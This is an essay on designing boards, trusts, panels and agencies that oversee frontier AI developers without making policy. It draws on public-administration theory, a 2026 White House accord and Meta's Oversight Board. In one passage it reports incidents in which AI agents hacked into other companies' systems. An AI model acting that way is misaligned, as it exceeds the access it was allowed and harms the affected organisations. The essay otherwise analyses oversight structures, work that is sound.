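# How to design governing bodies for frontier AI developers that do not make policy

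## The bodies in question and whom they answer to

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. These systems are called frontier models, and the companies are called frontier developers. The developers mostly decide for themselves what to train, how to test it, and when and to whom to release it. A governing body is a standing group with formal power over some of those decisions. It can be part of a company, a separate organization alongside it, or a body that oversees the whole industry.

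It is hard to design a governing body for frontier AI developers that does not make policy. If the body can stop dangerous releases, then by choosing which ones to stop, it also decides how much danger everyone else has to live with. That decision is policy, meaning a choice of goals, or of how much of one value to give up for another, that applies beyond the single case. Appointees may be very good at reading test results and still have no right to make that choice, since the people who would bear the danger did not pick them and usually cannot dismiss them. But a body that avoids anything resembling policy may have little left to decide.

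### Principals, agents and mandates

Suppose the owners of the flats in a building hire a manager to look after it. The owners are principals, meaning they give the manager her powers and can in theory take them back. The manager is their agent. Giving her those powers is delegation, and the contract is her mandate, a written statement of what she may decide, by what standard, and within what limits. For instance, she may approve any repair that costs less than £5,000, must keep the building up to the fire code, and may not raise the service charge.

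The owners hired her because she knows about boilers and they don't, which also makes it hard for them to tell whether she is doing the job well. The contract can't foresee everything, either. Suppose the boiler dies and she has to choose between a cheap, noisy replacement and a quieter, more expensive one. If both are within her limit and the contract doesn't mention noise, the decision is hers, and the owner who sleeps above the boiler room may feel it is an important one.

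AI developers are harder to govern than blocks of flats, partly because agents have agents of their own. Shareholders elect directors, directors appoint a committee, the committee relies on an auditor, and what the shareholders wanted can change a good deal on the way down. More seriously, the people who wake up cold in the building are the ones who hired the manager, but if a model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the mistake harms patients who never hired anybody. The principal of a body that oversees a developer is very often the developer itself, as if the building manager had hired her own fire inspector.

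### Where the bodies sit

A committee of a company's own board is the body closest to the people who run the company. OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in 2024, and OpenAI pays for it. The board could dissolve the committee were it not for commitments OpenAI made in 2025 to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Members of a board committee can see internal documents that no outsider would get. They are also directors, so they owe legal duties to the company.

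A trust is one step further removed from the company. It is a separate legal entity whose trustees influence the company by appointing some of its directors, and they do not rule on particular models. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and presumably pays its costs. A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

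A company can also set up a panel of outsiders and promise to obey it. The well-known example comes from social media, where Meta created the Oversight Board to rule on what may stay up on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board through a trust and could end it by letting the money run out.

No industry-run regulator for AI exists yet. Several proposals would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokerage firms fund and a federal agency supervises. The government would authorise the AI body and could withdraw that authorisation, and developers would pay dues to fund it. The closest existing body is an industry association that Google announced in 2023 in *Frontier Model Forum*. Membership was open to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety, and are willing to take part in joint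 work. The association's purpose was to share knowledge and support research, and its membership criteria give it no power to stop a member from doing anything.

The remaining body is a public agency, the United States' Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It sits in the Commerce Department, taxpayers fund it, and Congress could abolish it. Its name follows a September 2026 order in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". On paper the centre is an independent division of the department. In November 2026, however, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the request may turn out to matter little. Still, it shows how a body can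 come to answer to someone new without any change to its rules, so the person named in its founding document is only a first guess at whom it answers to.

The people who would bear the risk cannot directly replace a member in any of the five positions. They come closest with the agency, because they vote for the president and the Congress that control it. In the three company-made cases, the developer, its board or its stockholders can weaken or end the body, with varying difficulty. The independence of these bodies therefore depends heavily on the detailed terms that govern them. They may still be useful, since a board committee with full access may catch things that an agency never hears about.

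### The Accord of September 2026

All this could be treated as a matter for a few unusual companies until 29 September 2026, when Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories were Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In the lead-up to the accord, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, and several industry leaders had suggested slowing development.

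Each company committed itself to four layers of controls and audits. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces the wording, which comes to this:

- Internal controls monitor what the models can do, and whether they pursue the aims their developers intended, during training and after release. The areas named are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the controls must also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
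- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes whatever goes wrong.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all of this, receives the reports, and ensures that the company fixes the problems that come up.

Six very different companies have now each promised to have a governing body of the type closest to management. The promise is voluntary. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document has no legal force and provides for no penalties, no federal agency to supervise compliance and no certification process. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution".

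The Accord compares poorly with a constitution, which creates offices and sets rules for filling and vacating them. It has a single clause on the board committee, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) gives it in the same words as Republic World. The clause requires an "independent" committee of directors but doesn't define the word, which could mean independent of management, large shareholders, the AI industry, or all three. The committee is to "oversee and receive reports from" the teams and auditors and to "ensure any issues identified are remediated". A committee could read "ensure" as allowing it to hold back a release or dismiss an auditor who finds nothing, or it could read the whole sentence as an instruction to collect reports. Neither the clause nor the other passages that the two outlets printed contain a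 rule for removing committee members.

The Accord also lacks a standard from outside the company. Its opening calls for controls to ensure that a developer's technology "behaves as intended", presumably by the developer itself. A committee could claim to be doing its job if it only checked whether the technology does what the company wanted and left management to decide how much risk is too much. It could claim the same if it decided that question itself, but it would then be making policy, which the clause neither forbids nor gives any guidance on.

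Where the Accord has no rule, ordinary company law applies. In an American corporation, shareholders elect the directors, and the board normally chooses which directors serve on a committee. Zuckerberg, one of the six people who signed the Accord, controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can ultimately replace the directors who are to check whether Meta keeps to it. A committee at a company with scattered shareholders would face a different pressure, but the Accord does not distinguish between the two cases.

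Oversight of the auditors has a similar gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who may carry out an independent assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. An auditor might assess controls it helped design, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the major risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from strict rules about who may do them, so her remedies deserve some caution, but the omission is easy to confirm from the Accord's wording. It matters because the board committee relies largely on what the auditors tell it.

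### Deadlines, and who follows them up

On 3 December 2026 officials of the Super Intelligence Force, the government task force that follows up the Accord, met representatives of the companies and agreed on dates. CNA (2026) gives them from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor; announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
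| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; "aim to" have an independent board committee meet and review compliance with the Accord |

The wording on the committee is the weakest. The companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor, but they say only that they "will aim to" have the committee meet. The committee's task has also shifted a little, from ensuring that the company fixes problems to reviewing whether it complies with a one-page document that nobody can enforce. Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards for the controls they are supposed to audit.

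Trump announced the Force on 4 October 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, names its four leaders: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the Department of War; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They are to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI.

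At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter and created three committees, which cover reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and responsibility. CNA reported that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on carrying out the Accord. Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The four leaders told the companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not take up any new laws or rules. Breaking the Accord is not in itself an offence, so the FTC or the Justice Department would need to act under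 some other law.

The 120 days that began on 15 October end in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the board committees' deadline to meet. Unless Trump extends the Force or hands its work to someone else, the officials who negotiated the deadlines will have very little time to look at what the committees do. Trump has also said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he has not named members or explained how it would operate.

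Legislators may soon make the arrangements mandatory. The Accord states that it "may make sense" over time to turn its measures into law. Crowell & Moring point to an Illinois requirement for safety audits, new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress with provisions on corporate governance and third-party evaluation. Legislators could copy whatever the six boards improvise this winter, including the parts that received little thought.

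A committee at a frontier AI developer, or any trust, panel, industry regulator or agency with power over one, will soon need answers to three questions: what it may decide, who sits on it, and who can dismiss or overrule its members.

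## Telling policy from administration

If a governing body may apply limits but not choose them, its members need a way to tell the two activities apart. Scholars of government have argued for more than a century about whether such a way exists, and most start from Woodrow Wilson's essay *The Study of Administration* (1887).

### Wilson's line

Wilson wrote when American parties handed out government jobs as rewards. He wanted politicians to leave the offices alone, and he argued that "administrative questions are not political questions". Politicians set the tasks that officials carry out. Passing a tax law is outside administration, but assessing what each household owes and collecting it is administration. Wilson distinguished general plans from special means. Officials still use judgment about the means, much as a household lets its cook manage the fires and ovens.

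Wilson mainly wanted to protect officials from politicians. With AI, the worry is mostly that appointees will take over choices that belong to politics. A line between policy and administration would help with both problems, but Wilson admitted that any such line would run "up hill and down dale" and get lost among ifs and buts for anyone not trained to see it.

*The politics-administration dichotomy* (Overeem, 2010) traces criticism of the dichotomy to a 1933 essay by Luther Gulick, an American scholar of administration. Gulick argued that any official with discretion, meaning room to use his own judgment, is compelled to determine policy. This changed the subject somewhat, because Wilson had separated administration from politics, while Gulick and his successors asked whether anyone could separate it from policy, which is harder. Gulick still kept the division of labour, on the practical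 ground that specialisation seems to give better results.

Paul Appleby went further in 1949. He thought the labels depend on where a person stands in the hierarchy, because people at each level use "policy" for what they and their superiors decide and "administration" for what they can leave to subordinates. At an AI developer, the engineer who writes test questions may well regard the passing score as policy, while a senator regards it as a detail for technicians. If Appleby is right, a mandate that only forbids a body to "make policy" will mean different things to different readers.

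### Facts, values and a hole in a doughnut

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) that deciding what to do requires settling both facts and values, as *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) explains. A factual premise is a claim that evidence could in principle show to be true or false, and a value premise is a claim about what to aim at. Simon offered this distinction, which applies within a single decision, to replace the older idea that politicians decide and administrators act, since administrators make decisions too.

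A simple model of a release decision shows how this works. Suppose that releasing a model would bring benefits worth *B*, and would with probability *p* cause a harm of size *H*. Someone who cares only about expected totals would bar the release when

*p* × *H* > *B*, or equivalently *p* > *B*/*H*.

Testers can try to estimate *p*. If they put it at 1 in 1,000, someone who thinks the harm would be 500 times as large as the benefits would release the model, because the limit on *p* is then 1 in 500, while someone who thinks it would be 5,000 times as large would bar it, because the limit is then 1 in 5,000. These two people can agree on every measurement of the model and still reach different decisions. Adding everybody's gains and losses together, as the formula does, is a further value choice, since customers and shareholders may get most of *B* while hospital patients bear most of *H*.

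Dwight Waldo, a political scientist of Simon's generation, thought that this separation would not survive contact with real administration. Dubnick (2018), in *Demons, Spirits, and Elephants*, sets out his objections. Waldo held that the distinction between fact and value is more logical than real, that people would turn a tool of analysis into a programme of action, and that it pulls means away from ends when administration is about joining them. In 1952 he singled out efficiency, which many administrators treated as neutral. It isn't neutral if a testing team that prides itself on speed misses more dangers as a result. Simon replied in the same journal that Waldo had not defined his key terms and was arguing by metaphor. (In 1995 he said that there had been no real conflict, only different priorities.)

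Simon had a point about rigour, but the formula above makes Waldo's objection fairly precise. Nobody knows *p*. Honest testers might say that it lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and which end they act on depends on how bad it would be to err in each direction. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk. It brings a value judgment into the part of the decision that was supposed to be factual. The testers can avoid making that judgment by reporting the whole range and letting someone else choose how cautious to be, but this only works if there is such a person and they read the report.

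Overeem defends the old separation of administration from politics with an image from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut. Discretion exists only inside a ring of restrictions that some authority has set, so having it doesn't show that officials are doing what legislators do. Surveys showing that officials influence policy also can't refute a rule about what officials ought to do. But Overeem concedes that officials' growing part in forming policy makes a strict split between *policy* and administration "seriously problematic".

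For someone designing a governing body, the doughnut is most useful as a test. A decision is administration to the extent that the mandate already fixes the goal and the acceptable trade-off, and policy to the extent that the members must choose them. The distinction is therefore a matter of degree, and the same decision can be administration under one mandate and policy under another. The White House Accord's clause on board committees sets no limit on risk, so it constrains the members' discretion very little.

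### Goals and instruments

Central banks are a working example of this separation. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), by Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer, distinguishes goal independence, the freedom to choose the bank's aims, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to achieve them. It recommends that central banks have only instrument independence. Britain roughly follows this model. The government sets an inflation target of 2 per cent, and a Bank of England committee sets the interest rate it thinks will meet the target.

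Even with instrument independence, the committee's decisions help some people and hurt others, because a higher interest rate costs borrowers money and pays savers more. But the experts make those decisions to meet a numerical target that an elected government chose and can change. Where the goal is vague, the experts end up choosing part of it. Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue stable prices and maximum employment without defining either, and in 2012 the Federal Reserve itself announced that stable prices meant inflation of 2 per cent.

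An AI body would find this harder to copy than the comparison suggests. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, so everyone can see when a central bank misses its target. Nobody can publish a comparable figure for AI catastrophes, so a body could apply a standard that was far too lax for years and have a perfect record until a catastrophe happened. The elected principal would also have trouble writing the target, since there is no agreed unit of catastrophic risk.

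### The argument for keeping a body out of policy

The case for restricting a governing body to instruments has three premises:

1. People who trade one group's interests against another's should be people whom those groups can replace.
2. The affected groups cannot replace the members of a governing body.
3. The body can do its work without making such trades.

If all of these are true, the body should not make such trades.

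Federal judges in the United States are a hard case for the idea that only people the public can replace may trade one group's interests against another's, because they serve for life and regularly decide between groups. One could argue that their insulation is an advantage, and that it would also be an advantage in a body governing AI developers. A politician who faces an election next year gains from a popular release now and may have left office when the harm arrives. Many of the people at risk also live abroad or have not been born, so they cannot vote that politician out.

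Judges and central bankers work mostly under statutes that legislators can amend, which answers part of this objection. People who can be replaced still control the goal, even if they don't control each ruling, and the premise should probably be limited to that claim. People abroad and future people still have no vote, but they have no vote over a company's board committee either. Overeem quotes a related complaint from Waldo, that administrators know things citizens and politicians don't, and that this knowledge should enter into policy. Administrators can offer it as advice without making the decision.

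At least one developer supports the weakened premise. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI took the view that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI innovation, rather than any single lab, company or interest group.

The second premise, that the affected groups cannot replace the members, is weak for a public agency. Voters have some indirect control over a federal agency, and most people accept that kind of control for ambassadors and generals. Wilson likewise accepted permanent officials because they would serve chiefs who answered directly to public opinion. The premise is much stronger for a board committee or a trust, where no one at the top answers to the public. But a designer could make it false by giving affected people a way to dismiss members, and the argument would then no longer rule out letting the body make policy.

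The main difficulty is the claim that the body can do its work without trading one interest against another. Gulick would say that it can't, because discretion forces members to make policy. Dworkin compares discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only inside a ring of restrictions, and this answers Gulick where the mandate's restrictions are firm. A more troubling objection is that if the body declines to decide how much danger is too much, the company's management will decide instead.

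OpenAI wants Congress to require the most capable models to be evaluated by the federal centre (then CAISI, now CAISSI) before public release. The centre's role would be to evaluate the models and recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". Developers would remain responsible for deciding whether to release them, and would publish the findings and their responses. If the centre lacked the staff or hardware to finish in time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

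A centre of this kind would make almost no policy. But suppose the centre finds that a model substantially helps attackers, and it recommends stronger safeguards. The developer publishes the finding, explains why it disagrees, and releases the model. The developer's management has then decided how much risk other people will bear, and those people can't replace the management. OpenAI would presumably answer that Congress can use the findings to write binding limits, and it does propose enforceable consequences for companies that fail to meet their safety obligations. But until Congress writes such a limit, the company decides, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in an arrangement that leaves the decision to the company.

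So the first premise counts against the company at least as much as against the body. A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that two unaccountable deciders are no better than one, and that the body should send the question to the legislature. But legislatures are slow, and whoever sets the default for whether the model is sold in the meantime has made policy. The argument works well when a legitimate principal has set both the limit and the default. Otherwise, it gives no reason to prefer management's choice to the body's, and management stands to make money from the release.

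### Six decisions

The six decisions below are ones a governing body might face. Finding that a model has reached a fixed score is clearly administration. Setting that score is clearly policy, and so is making a pause depend on competitors' progress. Whether the other three are policy or administration depends on how much the mandate already specifies.

Choosing a test for whether a model can help with biological weapons is mostly a technical matter. Researchers can put written questions about laboratory methods to the model. They can also give untrained volunteers a harmless laboratory task and compare those who use the model with those who have only a search engine. Written questions cost little, but they may flag a model that answers textbook questions well and is no help to someone whose cell cultures keep dying. A trial with volunteers is closer to the real danger but takes much longer.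 Which test best detects the danger is largely a factual question if the mandate names that danger, for instance a model that lets a novice do what now takes a trained biologist. But if the mandate refers only to "biological risk", whoever picks the test also chooses a goal, by deciding whether to worry about novices, trained biologists or government laboratories.

The choice of the score that bars release depends on *B*/*H*. A lower cutoff blocks more of the dangerous models but also more of the harmless ones, including some that would have helped with medical research. Test results can't settle how many harmless models to give up for each dangerous one blocked. Setting the score would be administration, like setting an interest rate, if a legislature set a maximum chance of an attack and the body could work out the corresponding score. But nobody knows with any precision how scores relate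 to attacks, so the members would have to rely on their own degree of caution. For now, setting the score is policy even under a fairly good mandate.

Once the score exists, people who are good at measurement should determine whether a model has reached it. If the required score is 60 per cent and the model gets 58, with a margin of error of four points either way, the members need a rule for how to treat the margin. With such a rule, two competent people should reach the same answer, and an outsider can check it.

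The finding can still go wrong if the person who makes it dislikes the consequences. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, one of the company's reasons was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher capability threshold. Reaching one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Measuring capability is still not making policy, but this incentive is a good reason to have someone outside the company do the measuring.

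Releasing a model only to selected users involves both policy and administration, as OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the top level in its own risk framework. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days (*GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

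Judging that Astra met the definition of "Critical" meant applying a written standard, although OpenAI had written it. Deciding who gets the full capabilities is policy, because someone has to rank banks, hospitals, power companies and security researchers, and the ranking applies to every applicant. Tools that find weaknesses in software help attackers as well as defenders, so an organisation in the small group can repair its systems early, while a hospital outside it has to wait and hope that no attacker gets a similar tool. If a legislature had set the ranking, a body that checked whether an applicant really ran a power station would be doing administration. Under the arrangement that OpenAI announced, OpenAI chose who came first and also sells the model.

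A body that halts a training run may be administering policy or making it. The manager of a block of flats may shut off a boiler because it is leaking gas, but she may not decide that the building will do without heating. Under Anthropic's original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company was to pause the training of more powerful models temporarily if its scaling outran its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Enforcing this rule would have been administration, because the body would have had to judge whether the procedures were in place, which is mostly a matter of fact. A body that stopped a run because AI was advancing too fast for society would have been making policy. The length of a halt also matters. A two-day halt while engineers look for a fault does little harm and is easy to reverse.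 If the halt lasts six months, the members have in effect decided how fast the technology should develop, whatever their original reason.

The February 2026 rewrite removed that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the central change was that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In GovAI's summary, the company argues that if it slowed down to put safeguards in place while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and to work for the public benefit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has one with the same title.

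Some of this argument is factual, such as who is ahead and by how much. It is harder to know whether the competitor would be more careless, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that. Even with perfect answers to both questions, someone would still have to decide whether the public should accept more danger from Anthropic's models in exchange for less from a competitor's. This decision trades risks that other people bear and applies to every future model, so it is policy under any reasonable definition. It is also a decision about the pace of AI, which OpenAI thinks no single company should make.

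If every developer adopted the clause, it could require at most one of them to pause at any given time, because only one company can have a significant lead over all the others. In a close race it would require none of them to pause, although that is when developers are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic could fairly answer that a pause by one company in a close race might achieve very little, and that this is a reason for governments to set a rule for everyone.

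Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He also accepted that readers could easily have taken the old text as binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post argued that if the commitment had always been conditional, Anthropic could have written it that way, and that the move from an unconditional pause to a conditional one was massive.

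Both of them may be right, which is awkward for any body that has to apply the policy. A committee that faithfully enforced the text in January 2026 would have had to stop training whenever safeguards fell behind. By March it would have had to let training continue if a rival was close. Because the committee stayed out of policy, the company it oversaw would have set the rules it enforced.

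## How an oversight body comes to make policy

A body can also make policy without its members intending to. Its principals tell it to apply limits they have set, and some years later its decisions follow limits that nobody agreed to. This departure from the principals' original agreement is called drift.

Suppose a mandate tells a body to bar any model that would let a novice make a biological weapon. At first, the members test models with written questions. Later models can guide people through laboratory work, so the members add a trial with volunteers. This is lawful adaptation, because the goal and the acceptable risk are the same and only the facts have changed. If the members start barring models that help trained biologists because they now consider that the bigger danger, they have drifted, even if they are right about the danger. If they approve models without proper scrutiny because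 several of them hope to work for the developer, the developer has captured the body, meaning that the body now serves the interests of those it oversees.

Capture doesn't always make a body laxer. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an industry-run regulator and warns that established companies would want to set its membership threshold to their own advantage, because membership determines who pays and who votes. A large developer might also welcome a strict rule that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. If a developer wrote the body's mandate, the body can serve that developer from its first day without drifting.

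Members nearly always describe a change as a response to new facts, so outsiders have trouble telling whether the body is adapting or drifting from its mandate. A reasonable check is whether members could have reached the decision from the mandate and the new evidence alone.

### The mechanisms

Many mandates contain words that somebody has to define before anyone can apply them. A committee that must hold back models posing "unreasonable risk" can't rule on its first model without deciding what is reasonable. If testers estimate that the model adds a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of a serious attack on a hospital and the committee lets it through, the committee has accepted a level of risk that the principals never discussed. The principals may have left the word vague on purpose, since people who disagree about risk can often sign the same text if it only says "reasonable", which leaves their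 disagreement to the committee.

The next developer arrives with a model that adds the same risk and asks for the same treatment. Refusing would look unfair, so the members agree, and after a few such cases a decision about one model has become a rule for all of them. Developers speed this up because a company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run wants to know what the members will approve, and if there is no rule it will plan around the last ruling. The members can write that a decision settles only the case in hand, but companies will still rely on it.

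A body that can only give advice may still make policy if ignoring its advice is risky enough. If an outside evaluator advises a developer to delay releasing a model, and the developer's lawyers expect to see that advice in court if anything goes wrong, management will probably delay. The evaluator has then more or less made the decision, but without a decision-maker's usual duties to hear the other side and give reasons.

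Officials can get a similar result without writing anything down. For example, an official phones a developer and says that a smaller release would be welcome. The developer will need that official's goodwill for its next model, so it cuts the release. If the request had been a published rule, the company could have challenged it and other developers would have known what to expect.

Members who want to avoid making policy may decline to decide, but that leaves the default in place. If a model is already on sale, customers keep using it while the committee spends six months asking for better evidence. Outsiders can easily miss this kind of choice, because committees rarely publish reasons for decisions they didn't take.

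### Why the principals don't reverse it

Drift matters more because a body's principals often can't correct it. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) explains why. The paper is about Congress and the agencies that carry out laws such as the Clean Air Act, but its reasoning also applies to a body with power over an AI developer.

In a simple example, an oversight body's strictness runs from 0, where it lets every model through, to 100, where it lets none through. The body has two principals, a trust that wants a strictness of 80 and investors who want 40, and each prefers whatever is closer to its own figure. They bargain, agree on 55, and set up the body to apply that standard. Both must consent to any later correction.

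Now suppose the members themselves prefer 75 and begin deciding cases that way. The investors were 15 points from what they wanted and are now 35 points away, so they ask to go back to 55. The trust was 25 points away and is now only 5 points away, so it refuses, and the body stays at 75.

The same thing happens anywhere between 40 and 80, because any move within that range leaves one principal worse off, and that principal refuses. Above 80, both principals want a lower figure. If the members prefer 90 and choose it, the principals could agree on 80, or even on a figure close to 70, since the trust likes 70 exactly as much as 90 and the investors will push for the lowest figure it accepts. Members who foresee this stop at 80, the closest they can get to 90 without both principals wanting to lower it.

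| What the members prefer | Where the body settles | Who would like to return to 55 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 40 | The trust |
| 45 | 45 | The trust |
| 75 | 75 | The investors |
| 90 | 80 | The investors |

The agreed figure of 55 has no effect on where the body ends up unless something besides the principals' later consent holds the body to it. McCubbins and colleagues therefore treat a body's structure and procedures as an agreement made in advance, which limits what each principal can do afterwards. The principals need limits too, because the trust in this example gains from drift to 75 and so has a reason to encourage it.

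The room for drift depends on how far apart the principals' preferences are. If the trust wanted 60 and the investors 50, only positions between 50 and 60 would be safe from reversal. Giving several very different groups a veto over changes therefore gives the body more freedom, though the developer may think of it as a safeguard.

The model optimistically assumes that principals can make a correction without any loss to themselves. If the legal fees and bad publicity from reopening the agreement are as bad for each principal as losing 5 points, the safe range widens to between 35 and 85. The model also assumes that everyone can see what the body is doing. In a dispute over how to read test results, investors may not be able to tell 75 from 55, so they may not notice the change and object to it.

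Other assumptions in the model overstate the body's freedom. Real bodies decide several things at once, so the principals can trade. The investors might accept stricter tests for biological weapons in return for faster decisions on everything else. If there are two scales and each principal cares equally about both, only positions on the straight line between their preferred points are safe from reversal. The model also assumes that the principals can correct the body only by acting together. If the investors alone could cut the budget or dismiss members, the members would worry about the investors' reaction long before reaching 80. A court could pull the body back towards 55 if the mandate were precise enough for a judge to apply. The result also depends on decisions standing until both principals agree to change them, and an expiry clause would reverse that default.

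The political scientist Terry Moe was more sceptical about control through design. In *The Politics of Structural Choice* (1990), he argued that a body's creators usually have to compromise with opponents who don't want it to work well, and that the creators also fear what future officeholders will do with it. A body may therefore start with a structure that nobody would consider good for oversight. In the example, the mandate written by the trust and the investors may have been poor before the members did anything.

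### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is a useful test because Meta alone writes the content rules that the board applies. With a single principal, the safe range contains only the position that principal prefers, so the board should be unable to hold any position Meta dislikes unless Meta would lose something by reversing it.

Under the 2019 charter, members of the Oversight Board may interpret Meta's rules and order it to leave a post up or take it down. These orders bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law. Members may also recommend changes to the rules. Meta must consider each recommendation and reply in public, but it may reject it. On paper, then, Meta kept the power to make policy and gave the board the job of administering it.

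The charter still left room for the board to drift into making policy. It gives earlier decisions strong weight in similar cases, so rulings can build into precedent. It also requires members to pay attention to human rights norms on free expression, without specifying how much these norms count against Meta's own rules. From their first decisions in January 2021, the members filled this gap with a test from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, under which a restriction on speech must rest on a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. This test lets members criticise a rule itself as well as the way Meta applied it. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, defend the use of human rights law because it stands entirely outside the company. As members, they naturally think well of the board, but their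 argument has merit. Meta also adopted a human rights policy in March 2021, so it seems to have accepted the board's approach.

In its best-known case, the board declined to fill a gap in Meta's rules. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook, as Meta was then called, suspended Donald Trump's account indefinitely, a penalty its rules did not contain. It then asked the board to rule on the suspension. In May 2021 the board upheld the decision to restrict the account but found that Facebook could not impose a penalty with no standard and no end date. Rather than choose a length itself, the board gave Facebook six months to decide on a proportionate penalty consistent with its rules. It also criticised Facebook for trying to avoid its responsibilities by passing the question to the board.

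If the members had set Trump's suspension at two years, they would have written a rule for every head of state with a Facebook account. Instead, Facebook wrote the rule in June 2021, setting penalties of up to two years for public figures who break its rules during unrest. It gave Trump the maximum and restored his account in early 2023. The members' refusal to make policy was unusually clear, but it still had effects. The suspension they had criticised remained in force while Facebook decided what to do. They also gave detailed advice on how to treat influential users, and Facebook said it would fully adopt 15 of the 19 recommendations it counted.

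The Oversight Board has had more influence on policy through advice like this than its binding powers would suggest. For example, it recommended a single clear rule on health misinformation, and its tracking table lists that recommendation as implemented. According to Yoshino and Lemos, by July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and Meta had adopted roughly 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part.

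The 75 per cent is the board's own count, and it probably overstates the board's influence. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gave an earlier figure of 74 per cent of 317 recommendations, which included those still in progress and those that Meta described as work it already did. A recommendation does not change what Meta does if Meta is already doing it. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that Meta had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. Meta sorts 89 of these by status in an appendix, presumably those still open during the second half of that year. It had completed 21 and listed 49 as in progress, 17 as long-term and 2 as needing no further updates. Of the 43 that concerned policy, it had completed 6.

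A percentage also gives a clearer notification the same weight as a major rule change. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced an overhaul that, among other things, dropped Meta's restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill. The board responded in April with 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). By then the new rules were in force. This is roughly what the model predicts for a single principal. Meta takes much of the board's advice, perhaps because refusing looks bad and agreeing often takes little effort, but in this case it cared about the outcome and changed the rules before the board made its recommendations.

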